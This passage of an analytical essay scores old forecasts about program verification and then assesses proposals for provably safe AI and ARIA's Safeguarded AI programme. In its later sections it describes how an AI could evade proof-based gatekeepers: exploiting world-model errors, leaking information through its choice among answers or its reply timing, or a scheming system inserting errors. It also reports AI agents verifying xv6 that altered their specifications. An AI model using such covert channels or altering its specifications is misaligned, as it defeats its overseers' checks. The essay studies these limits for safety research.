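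The errors these studies found were mostly in assumptions and unverified parts, where Smith and Fetzer had said proofs would not help. Neither study found a false step in a machine-checked proof, even though hardly anybody reads such proofs. But most of the bugs were ordinary programming mistakes that had little to do with the philosophical gap between mathematics and the world, and verifying more of the code could in principle have prevented many of them. The studies cannot show how often physical faults cause trouble by comparison, because Fonseca and colleagues left hardware out and Yang and colleagues tested only compilers.

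Lipton, one of the 1979 critics of verification, has since published evidence in its favor on his blog. A 2019 post, *A clever way to find compiler bugs*, repeats the finding about the bugs missing from CompCert under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

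## Whose predictions came true?

The 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis still annoys people. Lipton wrote in 2019 that Harry Lewis of Harvard planned to include it in a book of classic computer science papers, and that one of Lewis's colleagues wanted it left out because of its "polemical overreach". Lewis included it. Whether the critics overreached depends largely on whether their predictions came true. The advocates of program verification made bold predictions too.

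### The forecasts

Most of the critics' forecasts come from the 1979 paper, and one comes from James Fetzer's 1988 article. The boldest forecast by verification's supporters is in Dijkstra's 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*. John McCarthy's forecast about contracts is in his 1989 draft.

Tony Hoare made forecasts over four decades. His 1969 paper on axioms discussed when programmers would take up proofs. In 2003 Hoare's *The Verifying Compiler* challenged researchers to build a compiler that checks a program's correctness before it runs, which James King had proposed in his 1969 dissertation. *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (Hoare, 2005) urged researchers to build it within fifteen years, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of King's proposal. *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) then set out a fifteen-year research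 programme.

Few of these people said exactly what would prove them right. For the others, the fourth column gives a test based on the rest of their writing. The verdicts are as of October 2026.

| Who | Year | Forecast | What would count as true | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare | 1969 | Proofs "will not become widespread" without "considerably more powerful proof techniques" | Adoption waits for better tools | It did | True |
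| Hoare | 1969 | The advantages "will eventually outweigh the difficulties" | Developers choose proofs because they are worth the cost | Some makers of chips, trains and cloud services do, but most developers do not | Partly true |
| Dijkstra | 1972 | Systems "virtually free of bugs" for "a few percent in man-years" | Programmers can do this before 1980 | They could not | False |
| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | Program proofs "will not play the same key role" as proofs in mathematics | Most software development does without them | It does | True so far |
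| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" | No verifier accepts a program that does a real job | Verifiers have accepted several | False |
| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | Fully automated verifiers are "out of the question" | Nobody can leave a verifier to work alone | People can for many small programs, but not yet for large ones | False for small programs, open for large ones |
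| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | "No community could develop." | Nobody builds on anyone else's proofs | Thousands of theorems rest on shared libraries | False |
| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | "There is no reason to believe" that a changed program is easier to verify | A new proof costs as much as the first | The recorded changes to seL4 cost about a third as much or less | False |
| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | Severity of failure is "directly proportional" to belief that failure is impossible | Measurements of both | Nobody seems to have made any | Too vague |
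| Fetzer | 1988 | A completely reliable general method is "not even a theoretical possibility" | No proof alone can guarantee what a machine does | None can | True, but not a forecast |
| McCarthy | 1989 | "The day will come when many contracts" require formal verification | Buyers commonly insist on it | A few standards require some, and others allow or recommend it | Undecided |
| Hoare | 2003 | A verifying compiler as "a standard tool" | Programmers have it in a widely used set of tools by about 2020 | Such compilers exist, but mostly for specialists | Missed the deadline |
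| Hoare and colleagues | 2007 | A theory, a toolset and a collection of verified programs | All three by 2022 | The programs exist, but no single toolset does | Partly true |

### The message "VERIFIED"

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets the message "NOT VERIFIED". The programmer keeps changing the program and resubmitting it, but always gets the same message. They expected this because they believed that any sufficiently large and complex human creation is imperfect.

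The reason may be true, but the prediction does not follow from it. A verifier only checks whether a program meets its specification. A program can do that and still be slow, be awkward to use, or behave incorrectly in ways the specification doesn't cover.

The forecast soon proved wrong. By the mid-1980s people had verified a network interface with more than 4,200 lines of code, fourteen times the length of the imagined program. They later verified software for the Paris Metro, and then the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel.

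Lewis's colleague had a point about this part of the paper, even if, as a defender might say, the critics were thinking of bigger programs. They wrote elsewhere about the "basic impossibility" of verifying anything big and adaptable enough for practical work, and running trains is practical work.

Nobody had yet verified a system in Cobol, a language for business software, that printed real cheques, so the critics also doubted that many such systems would ever be verified. This more modest forecast has been much more accurate than the one about the message, since none of the best-known verified systems is a payroll or billing program.

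"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was also right about what a verifier's "VERIFIED" message would leave out. It argued that a programmer who somehow received the message would still not know within what limits the program works or what happens beyond them. The later failures of verified systems mostly happened outside the limits of the proofs.

### Can a verifier work alone?

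The forecast about automatic verifiers is hard to score because "fully automated" has two meanings. One is that the verifier decides correctly about every possible program. Logicians had known since the 1930s that no such verifier can exist, so in that sense the critics were not predicting anything.

They mentioned a better test, which was whether anyone could build the "out-to-lunch system" that Ralph London had described. People could leave such a system to produce proofs while they were away. London supported verification, but he doubted that anyone could make a reasonably reliable one.

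Dijkstra, a leading advocate of verification, shared the critics' mistaken doubts about automatic theorem proving. He wanted programmers to follow certain rules, such as never writing a loop without proving that it stops. He thought that enforcing these rules mechanically would require an automatic theorem prover, and he had "no existence proof" for one. He therefore left them to the programmer's self-discipline, "for the time being and perhaps forever".

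Hoare was surprised too. In his 2009 retrospective, Hoare called the progress in automated proof spectacular and said he had not expected it. He estimated how far it had come since 1969:

| What improved | By roughly |
|---|---|
| Computer memory | 1,000 times |
| Computer speed | 1,000 times |
| Cost of a computer | 1,000 times cheaper |
| Algorithms that look for proofs and counterexamples | at least 1,000 times more efficient |
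| **All four multiplied** | **1,000,000,000,000 times** |

Hoare admitted that the multiplication was crude. A computer with a thousand times as much memory does not find proofs a thousand times faster. But he reasonably concluded that verification researchers now found it easier to use the tools than to work without them.

AI systems have since come closer to passing London's test. They can often write a small program and its proof without supervision if somebody supplies the specification. The researchers who used AI agents to verify the xv6 operating system could not have left them unsupervised for long, because the agents changed specifications and once proved a useless theorem about power failures.

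### Sharing proofs and changing programs

The critics expected no community to form because they thought that "no verification bears any necessary connection to any other verification." If so, someone proving a program correct could borrow nothing from another person's proof. In fact, people seldom read each other's proofs, but they routinely use each other's theorems. By 2007, Hoare and colleagues could cite loyal users of several proof tools and competitions between the makers of rival ones.

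The same manifesto also concedes a point to the critics, giving as its main scientific risk that programs vary so much that "verification experience cannot readily be transferred from one program to the next". Both sides were partly right, because a theorem about whole numbers or lists is useful in verifying many programs, but the invariants of an operating-system kernel are of little use to somebody verifying payroll software.

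Transferring a verification from one version of a program to the next is easier. The critics saw "no reason to believe" this, although Hoare had given one in the same journal ten years earlier. He wrote that programmers can always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. Maurer repeated this point in his letter.

In the seL4 team's records, every update to the proofs took less work than the original proof, but one small change still took a lot of work because it broke invariants throughout the kernel. Predicting the work from the size of a change would therefore sometimes be badly wrong. The critics' prediction was worse, since they saw no reason to expect that updating a proof would take less work than the original.

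### Dijkstra's revolution

Dijkstra's forecast is the easiest to score because he gave a date and a rough figure. He said that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the kind of system that was then straining their ability, with a few percent of the labour and almost no bugs. He called this one of the possible futures and knew it would sound fantastic.

Dijkstra thought three conditions had to hold. First, people had to recognise the need for change. He believed they had done so since 1968, when a conference in Garmisch, Germany, openly admitted that there was a software crisis. Second, there had to be economic pressure. Hardware makers expected their prices to fall by a factor of ten in the next decade, while software for a system already cost about as much as its hardware. If each cost $1 million and only the hardware price fell, to $100,000, software would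 make up 91% of the bill. Dijkstra did not think society would put up with this, but on the whole it did.

The third condition was that the change had to be technically possible. He gave six arguments for this:

1. If programmers write only programs that they can fully understand, they choose between much simpler alternatives.
2. They also have far fewer alternatives to consider.
3. If they develop the proof along with the program, the proof guides the design.
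4. Good abstractions can keep the effort roughly in proportion to a program's length.
5. Simpler programming languages help people to think clearly.
6. People can divide more problems into neat layers than they might expect.

Several of Dijkstra's arguments were good advice. The programmers of the Paris Metro's Line 14 did their proofs while they wrote the software, as he advised in his third argument. His fourth argument has held up less well. He had heard that effort grows with the square of a program's length, but said that nobody had been able to prove it. Studies of seL4 and other large proofs later found that the effort of proving grows with the square of the specification's length. These studies don't refute him directly, because he was writing about the effort of designing and understanding programs, but they count against the hope that proofs would make large systems cheap to build.

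The savings he promised were also too large to come from eliminating debugging alone. Hoare had estimated in 1969 that removing errors could account for two-thirds of a project's cost, counting computer time. If programmers stopped making errors, a third of the cost would remain. To reach 3%, they would also have had to cut the cost of everything else by a factor of eleven.

Nothing like this happened. In 2007 Hoare and colleagues still estimated that half of development effort went into finding and correcting mistakes. This figure and the one from 1969 are rough, but they give no sign of a revolution in between.

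Dijkstra predicted that programs would have almost no bugs and take less effort to write. A few programs with almost no bugs in their verified parts did appear, about thirty years later than he predicted. His prediction about effort still hasn't come true, since the original seL4 project took about ten times as much effort as writing the kernel alone.

### Hoare's patience

Hoare was much more cautious in 1969. He predicted that proofs would not spread until considerably more powerful techniques were available, and that even then they would not be easy. He was right about both. He also predicted that the advantages of proofs would "eventually" outweigh the difficulties. He gave no date, so delay can't refute this prediction, but it has come true where errors are very expensive.

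Forty years after his 1969 paper, Hoare wrote that he had never expected widespread use in industry before he retired, and that by 1999, when he retired, this expectation had been "entirely fulfilled". The 1969 paper does not contain this forecast, which would have been a remarkably good one. People tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were, so this one should count for less than published forecasts.

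Hoare was less successful at predicting why companies would change. For years he and others had supposed that a fatal accident, perhaps with an expensive lawsuit, would persuade managers to consider proofs. But when a bug destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers first responded by testing more. Hoare thought this reasonable, because a test that exercised the faulty code would have exposed the error before launch.

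Hacking did interest the software industry. Hoare called it "totally unpredicted and unpredictable". Attackers looked for errors that no sensible test would have found, and they sometimes shut down business around the world, at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. In 1969 Hoare had correctly predicted that the cost of errors would drive people towards proofs, but he had not foreseen that attackers would cause that cost.

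His assertions became common in industry without the proofs. When he joined Microsoft after retiring, he was surprised to find programmers putting assertions in their code so that overnight tests would show where errors occurred. They removed the slower assertions before selling the product.

### The verifying compiler

In 2003, Hoare described what would count as success for the verifying compiler. Programmers would have it as a standard tool. Researchers would have used it to check the security and basic soundness of millions of lines of open-source software and to verify the most critical parts more thoroughly, removing thousands of errors along the way. He thought a challenge on this scale might take a thousand person-years.

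Whether anyone has built a verifying compiler depends on how much it has to check. Hoare's definition covers "types, assertions, and other redundant annotations". Ordinary compilers have checked types for decades, so on the weakest reading of this definition, verifying compilers existed before he issued the challenge. He must have wanted more, because he listed the project as "abandoned in 1970s". Dafny comes close to what he had in mind. It checks a program against its specification, and Amazon uses it for real products, though most programmers have never needed it.

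Verifying millions of lines is further away. The xv6 researchers took 102 days to verify 6,657 lines of open-source code not designed for verification, or about 65 lines a day. At that rate, a million lines would take 42 years. Many teams could work at once, but the effort may grow faster than the program. The forecast seems to have been wrong about timing but may still come true, especially as AI systems improve.

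Hoare also looked forward to a day when commercial software would have an 80% chance of needing no correction for ten years after delivery, though he gave no date. If corrections occur randomly at a steady rate, this means an average of about 0.22 corrections per product per decade, because e^−0.22 is about 0.8. Software that is corrected every month gets 120 corrections in a decade, so that day is a long way off.

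Hoare foresaw some of the obstacles. He expected that in old programs many errors would be too rare to be worth correcting, and many proofs would fail only because nobody had written down an obvious precondition. Some programs might depend on their own faults. By 2007 he and his colleagues had added that too few people were trained and that universities rewarded quick publication more than years of work on tools.

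Experts were not good at judging which challenges were hard. In 2003 Hoare compared his proposal with other challenges in computing and marked a professional-standard Go program as "too difficult". In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best professional Go players.

The 2007 programme from Hoare and colleagues had three goals: verified programs, a coherent toolset and a comprehensive theory of programming. The most progress has been on the programs, which were meant to replace ones in service and "continue to evolve in a verified state". CompCert and seL4 have both done this. People have many separate tools rather than one coherent toolset. Progress on the theory is hard to judge because nobody said how comprehensive it had to be.

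### What do standards require?

In a 1989 draft replying to the 1979 paper and to Fetzer, McCarthy wrote that many contracts would one day require computer-aided verification of "at least some of the specifications". Verification was still not widely used commercially after almost thirty years, but he thought its advocates should not give up, because plenty of scientific and engineering problems had taken much longer to solve.

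Standards are the best place to look, because contracts often refer to them. Three of the most important treat formal methods differently:

| Standard | What it covers | Treatment of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C | Aircraft software | Allows them to replace some tests and reviews |
| EN 50128, for many years the European standard | Railway software | Highly recommends them at the two highest safety levels, but accepts other combinations of techniques |
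| Common Criteria | Security of computer products | Requires them at the highest of seven levels |

Even at the highest level of the Common Criteria, developers have to prove only that a formal design agrees with a formal specification, not that the code follows the design. An aircraft maker can satisfy DO-178C without proving anything, although proofs may now count toward compliance.

So a buyer can demand formal verification, and some do, but software contracts do not usually require it. We can't say how far off McCarthy was, because he gave no date and did not say how many contracts are "many". "Some of the specifications" is also a weak condition. If a type check counts, any contract that requires a language with strict types already fulfils the forecast, and he can hardly have meant that.

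### Claims that events could not settle

De Millo and colleagues said that the severity of a failure is directly proportional to the designer's belief that it cannot happen. Taken literally, this means that doubling the belief would double the severity, but there is no unit for measuring either.

Researchers could test a weaker version of the critics' prediction by comparing similar systems built with and without proofs. If the critics were right, the systems with proofs would have fewer safeguards, and their failures would do more harm. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and individual examples support both sides. Euclid's designers left out a safeguard because they expected proofs, while the makers of Line 14's software kept their safeguards.

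Fetzer was right that no verification method can be both generally applicable and completely reliable, but this does not show foresight, because he was making a point about logic that no later event could have refuted. Even if a thousand more systems had been verified, each proof would still have rested on premises about a machine.

His warning still had some use nineteen years later, when Hoare and colleagues wrote that people can establish a program's correctness "with mathematical certainty", and that a proof checked by software is "free from error". Two proof checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is a counterexample to the second claim. But Hoare and colleagues also wrote that perfect correctness was an ideal that people might never achieve, even in theory.

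### Possible, useful or normal?

Much of the disagreement about who won comes from people using different tests. The 1979 paper fails or passes depending on which of its own claims one chooses:

| Test | What De Millo and colleagues claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Verifying a system that does a real-world task is a "basic impossibility" | People have done it repeatedly |
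| Is it useful? | Proofs that nobody can read, understand and refine are "worthless" | Intel, Amazon and railway companies have paid for proofs that hardly anybody reads |
| Is it normal practice? | Proofs will not play "the same key role" as in mathematics | Most programmers have never written one |

The advocates do well on the first test. They do well on the second only for software whose failures are very expensive, because for software in general, testing and corrections have usually been cheaper than verification. On the third test, the critics and Hoare (in 1969) were right and Dijkstra was wrong.

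Hoare accepted in 2009 that there would always be a point beyond which writing a specification costs more than it is worth and testing is adequate and cheaper. AI systems may move that point by making proofs cheaper, but somebody would still have to decide what each program should do.

The best forecast of the period came from unnamed supporters of program verification. According to their critics, De Millo and colleagues, some supporters already conceded in 1979 that proofs were unworkable for the vast majority of programs. They thought the effort worthwhile only for a few crucial uses, such as air-traffic control, missile systems and space exploration. The critics rejected even this, arguing that nobody would ever read the proofs, however much was at stake.

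## What does the dispute imply for claims of provably safe AI?

Since 2023 several AI researchers have proposed using mathematical proofs to stop powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Like the advocates of program verification, they think a proof can justify trusting a computer, but they want proofs to cover drones, laboratories and power grids as well as programs. Their critics have repeated many of the old arguments against program verification, usually without mentioning the earlier dispute.

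### Two claims of different strength

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the boldest claim, that proof is the only way to guarantee that people keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. It argued that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Their proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run software without a valid one. Devices would work similarly. A drone, for example, would take off only after its hardware had checked a proof that the flight obeyed the rules.

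Tegmark and Omohundro applied this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. People would still choose the specifications, with help from AI.

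A year later Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a more careful claim. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the co-authors. Their name for the approach, guaranteed-safe AI, covers a family of proposals with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
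- The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not, or, at its weakest, an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable only as computing time increases. But the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

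Dalrymple and colleagues wanted such a model because tests alone give too little assurance of safety. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this conclusion is too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of covering a million miles without failing. The result may also stop applying if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

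### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme when it began in 2024, wanted to show that AI could do useful work in settings such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped governments would agree that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, software that checks a proof before an AI's proposal takes effect.

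In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected the AI companies to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She chose cybersecurity partly because verified components, including the seL4 kernel, had withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter, in an American military research programme.

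By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects and inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team would then attack the software. Cohn had asked that claims about VIPER be similarly clear about their assumptions.

Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, still thinks the original idea is technically feasible. But in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said it would come too late to be the main protection against dangerous AI, and that countries were no longer likely to agree to use it. He expected useful tools for modelling the world by the end of 2027, though at the time of the interview there was only theory.

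The programme has therefore moved to software, where verification has worked before. Ammann and Dalrymple gave other reasons for the change, so they were not admitting that the critics were right about the physical world. But the change does mean that nobody has yet tested the larger claim.

### Who has revived the old arguments?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) criticized both papers in detail. His main objection was the same as Fetzer's: people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. None of his fourteen references comes from the earlier dispute, and he wrote only that engineers had understood such limits for decades.

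Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

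Others had made similar points. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accepted that verification is useful but said that a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

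Ammann answered these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment on her post, Omohundro wrote that scepticism about formal methods "hit a tragic peak in 1979" with the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, which he said had set computer science back by decades. He also linked to a 2002 column about the "proof of correctness wars", apparently the one Fetzer answered.

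Omohundro overstated the 1979 paper's influence. Researchers were already struggling to verify operating systems when it appeared, and researchers later verified railway software, a compiler and a kernel. Most companies did without proofs because proofs were expensive and testing and fixing errors worked well enough.

He also argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, because powerful AI will find its weaknesses. Hoare's 1996 survey is evidence against this as a general rule, since the telephone network was dependable without proofs, but the survey was about accidental failures, not attacks.

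### Guarantees about a model

Fetzer's argument does little to undermine the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, because Dalrymple and colleagues had already defined the guarantee relative to a world model. Dickson accused the proposals' supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, replied that the approach only requires a measurable limit on the risk.

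This is a fair defence of the 2024 paper, but not of everything in the 2023 one. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that it would be "provably physically impossible" for hardware to break its rules, and compared those rules to laws of physics. Row-hammer attacks, in which a program changes bits in memory it never writes to, show that real hardware can behave differently from its description in a proof.

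They also wrote that even the most powerful AGI could not fake safety by proving a false theorem. But that depends on the proof checker being correct, as the AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

Ammann replied to Dickson that a model can be accurate without being exact. Even if engineers cannot predict a machine's exact temperature, they may be able to say that it will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be enough for a safety proof. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it cannot. Engineers using one don't need complete measurements of the system's starting state, though Dickson had supposed they did.

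This is a good answer wherever people have solid reasons for the limit. But a limit is also a claim about the world, and it can be wrong because people overlooked something, as the designers of the missile-warning system in Smith's example overlooked the moon.

Ammann would therefore also monitor the system while it runs. If the measurements departed from the model, a more cautious backup would take over. Hatfield-Dodds called this an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. His remark is unfair to the proposal, though it is a better objection to the word "guaranteed". The monitor checks the assumptions on which the guarantee depends, and the makers of the Paris Metro's Line 14 kept a similar safeguard for the same reason.

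Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The same question arose with VIPER, whose manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents than the people proving its design. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would still have to trust the hardware. Her 2026 thesis lists the problem among those that need more research.

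### Specifying harm

One reason Dalrymple and colleagues gave for fearing advanced AI is that people find it hard to specify a task without leaving a substantial gap between what they write and what they mean. A safety specification can have the same gap, as Smith's refrigerator shows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, and suggested using several specifications at once.

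Ammann proposed a narrower specification, which would only have to define the states a particular system must stay out of, rather than everything people value. For example, an operator might require a power grid to keep its voltage within certain limits. AI tools could look for surprising consequences of the specification, and anybody could read and criticise it, which is harder to do with the effects of an AI company's training methods.

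Like the redundant specifications and prototypes recommended in the 1980s, these suggestions help people find mistakes but cannot show that none remain. They also work better for a power grid than for a chatbot. Dickson pointed out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so even a perfect test for fakes would not identify misinformation. Ammann agreed that her approach was unsuitable for chatbots.

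### Three proofs about DNA

The claims about DNA show how a modest theorem can become a much stronger public claim. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said meeting that standard would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the DNA in humans does.

Dickson thought it would require a simulation of the whole body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were equally simple and never affected one another, simulating a body for a year would take nearly a billion billion times as much work.

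Omohundro later replied that a safety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the machine would refuse to make any others. He said that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to judge whether DNA was safe. Ammann suggested a third theorem, which would show that a virus cannot infect people. One could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in.

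| Proposal | What somebody would prove | How harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | The design is safe for humans | Somebody's definition of "safe" leaves out a danger |
| Omohundro, in his later comment | The machine makes only sequences on the list | The board approves a harmful sequence |
| Ammann | The virus cannot enter human cells | The model of the proteins is wrong, or the DNA does harm without infecting anyone |

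Dickson's estimate therefore does not apply to the last two. A computer can easily compare a sequence with a list, although somebody must also prevent tampering with the machine. Ammann's version is far beyond current abilities, as she said herself, and would also block some useful gene therapies. But a reader of the 2023 paper would have expected the theorem in the first row. Buyers of VIPER made a similar mistake when they read that somebody had proved its design correct.

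The word "prove" caused a similar confusion when Tegmark and Omohundro compared their proposal to drug regulation. Drug companies have to "prove" to a regulator that a medicine meets safety standards, and under the proposal, developers of a potentially harmful AI would have to do the same. But drug companies use clinical trials, which give statistical evidence, not mathematical proofs. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. That demand is closer to drug regulation, because developers could meet it with measurements.

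### Networks that nobody wrote to a specification

Hoare's method assumes that a programmer has a purpose for each part of a program and can write it down as an assertion. A neural network consists of numbers that a computer adjusted until the outputs were good enough, so there are no such purposes to write down. Even a small modern language model has a few billion of these numbers, which Hatfield-Dodds said was far more than verification tools could handle.

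He added that there is no use pretending a computer's arithmetic is exact. On most computers, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Harrison had proved limits on such errors for individual functions in Intel's chips, but a language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces.

This difference clearly helps the critics if the aim is to prove that a large network is safe, but most of the proposals' supporters agree that this is out of reach. They want to verify something smaller:

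- In Omohundro's design, the network has to supply a proof with each solution, and a gatekeeper checks the proof without examining the network.
- Dalrymple would also let a large network build small ones that each do a single task, and verify those.
- Tegmark described a network that had learnt to add. Software turned what it had learnt into a Python program, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. He called this a toy example.

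If these methods work, the critics have the stronger case only for tasks where nobody can write a specification or a replacement program. Hatfield-Dodds expects such tasks to remain, because machine learning does some things better than any program people could write by hand, and he doubts that companies would give up those tasks. Dalrymple roughly estimated that only 5–12% of economic output comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough.

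### People in the model

The difficulty of modeling people also supports the critics' case. Barwise thought a computer user was much harder to model than the solar system, and a world model for AI might have to cover millions of users. One commenter replying to Ammann asked how anybody could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

Another reader worked out an answer from Ammann's post. An AI system can influence people only through what it tells them, so one could limit how much information it gives out. Ammann wanted to accept a solution only if it came with a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The system could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

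Smith's factoring problem shows how this would work. Suppose that somebody asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 30, with the smaller one first:

| Specification | Permitted answers | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A × B = 30 | 2 and 15; 3 and 10; 5 and 6 | 1.6 bits |
| A × B = 30, and A is as small as possible | 2 and 15 | none |

With the looser specification, the system could use its choice among the three answers as a signal. Dalrymple thought an engineering design might need about fifty such tiebreakers to leave only one answer.

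The limit covers a single answer, so a thousand questions could let out a thousand bits, enough for a short sentence, and nobody knows how many bits are safe. The same reader also noted that the system could send signals through the time it takes to reply. If it can choose any minute within an hour, its choice carries nearly six bits. The seL4 proofs leave out timing too.

Ammann's main reply was to narrow the claim. She recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not where the result depends on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters discuss such closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that it is necessary, though he admitted that the two arguments often came from different people. The gap is still real, because a safe power grid would not protect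 anybody from an AI system that does harm elsewhere.

### Searching for gaps

The moon set off the alarm at Thule by accident. But a capable AI system may search through a huge number of plans, and a plan that exploits a mistake in the world model may look better than any plan that doesn't.

Suppose a verifier approves 1,000 plans, including ten harmful ones that it approves because the model is wrong about them. Someone who picks an approved plan at random has a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. But if the model's mistake also makes those ten plans look cheaper than the rest, a system that chooses the cheapest approved plan will get a harmful one every time.

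This point helps those who want proofs instead of tests, because a determined attacker will look for the cases that testers missed, while a proof covers every case in the model. But it also strengthens Smith's argument, because the attacker can look for whatever the model leaves out. An assumption's failure rate in ordinary use may then be a poor predictor of its failure rate under attack.

Ammann limited her approach to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles without doing experiments. This deals with Goertzel's worry about revised physics, if people can tell when a system has passed that limit.

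She also described a way to reduce what people have to prove. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety if it took over within the next step or two. This works well for trains, which can usually stop, but it doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

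### Probabilities instead of certainty

Fetzer showed that people cannot be certain what a machine will do. Dalrymple and colleagues can accept this and still ask for a proof that the chance of harm is below one in a thousand. The difference between certainty and a limit on the probability of harm therefore helps supporters of guaranteed-safe AI.

It helps them less than it may seem to, because the proven probability is itself a statement about the model. The chance of harm in the real world cannot be greater than the chance of harm within the model plus the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. These figures are invented:

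| Proven limit on harm within the model | Chance that the model is wrong | Limit on harm in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Improving the model changes the total a great deal more than making the proof a thousand times stricter, which hardly changes it. The figure in the middle column has to come from experience or judgement, because no proof within the model can supply it. Dijkstra had made a similar objection when De Millo and colleagues compared a long proof to Rabin's test for prime numbers.

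The weakest guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues allow is that an estimate of the risk will be right if a computer works on it for long enough. Ammann acknowledged that on any given day the estimate may leave out a whole class of dangers.

Dalrymple and colleagues supported their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood bridges better. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had used bridges, with their wide safety margins, to argue against relying on proofs. The history of bridges supports using good models and wide margins, but it doesn't show that formal proofs are necessary.

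### Cheaper proofs

The biggest change in favour of the proposals since 2024 is that AI systems can write long proofs, as they did for the xv6 operating system. No group of people could have verified a model of a national power grid if the proofs took as much work as seL4's.

Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs. But he thought it would not be much use for the earlier work of building models and specifications until it was far more capable than people, which would be too late. The results so far do not settle this, because they come from software and mathematics, where people already know how to write models. Even there, the agents working on xv6 left much of the design to people.

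Ammann thinks AI can suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, but she does not want it to write the whole model, because a mistaken or scheming system could then insert an error. In her 2026 thesis, she recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine.

Dalrymple imagines many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, reviewing the scientific assumptions with help from AI, while the proofs become too complicated for anyone to understand. That would be a larger social process than any De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, though they would have been surprised to see it applied to the assumptions instead of the proofs.

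### Two theorems side by side

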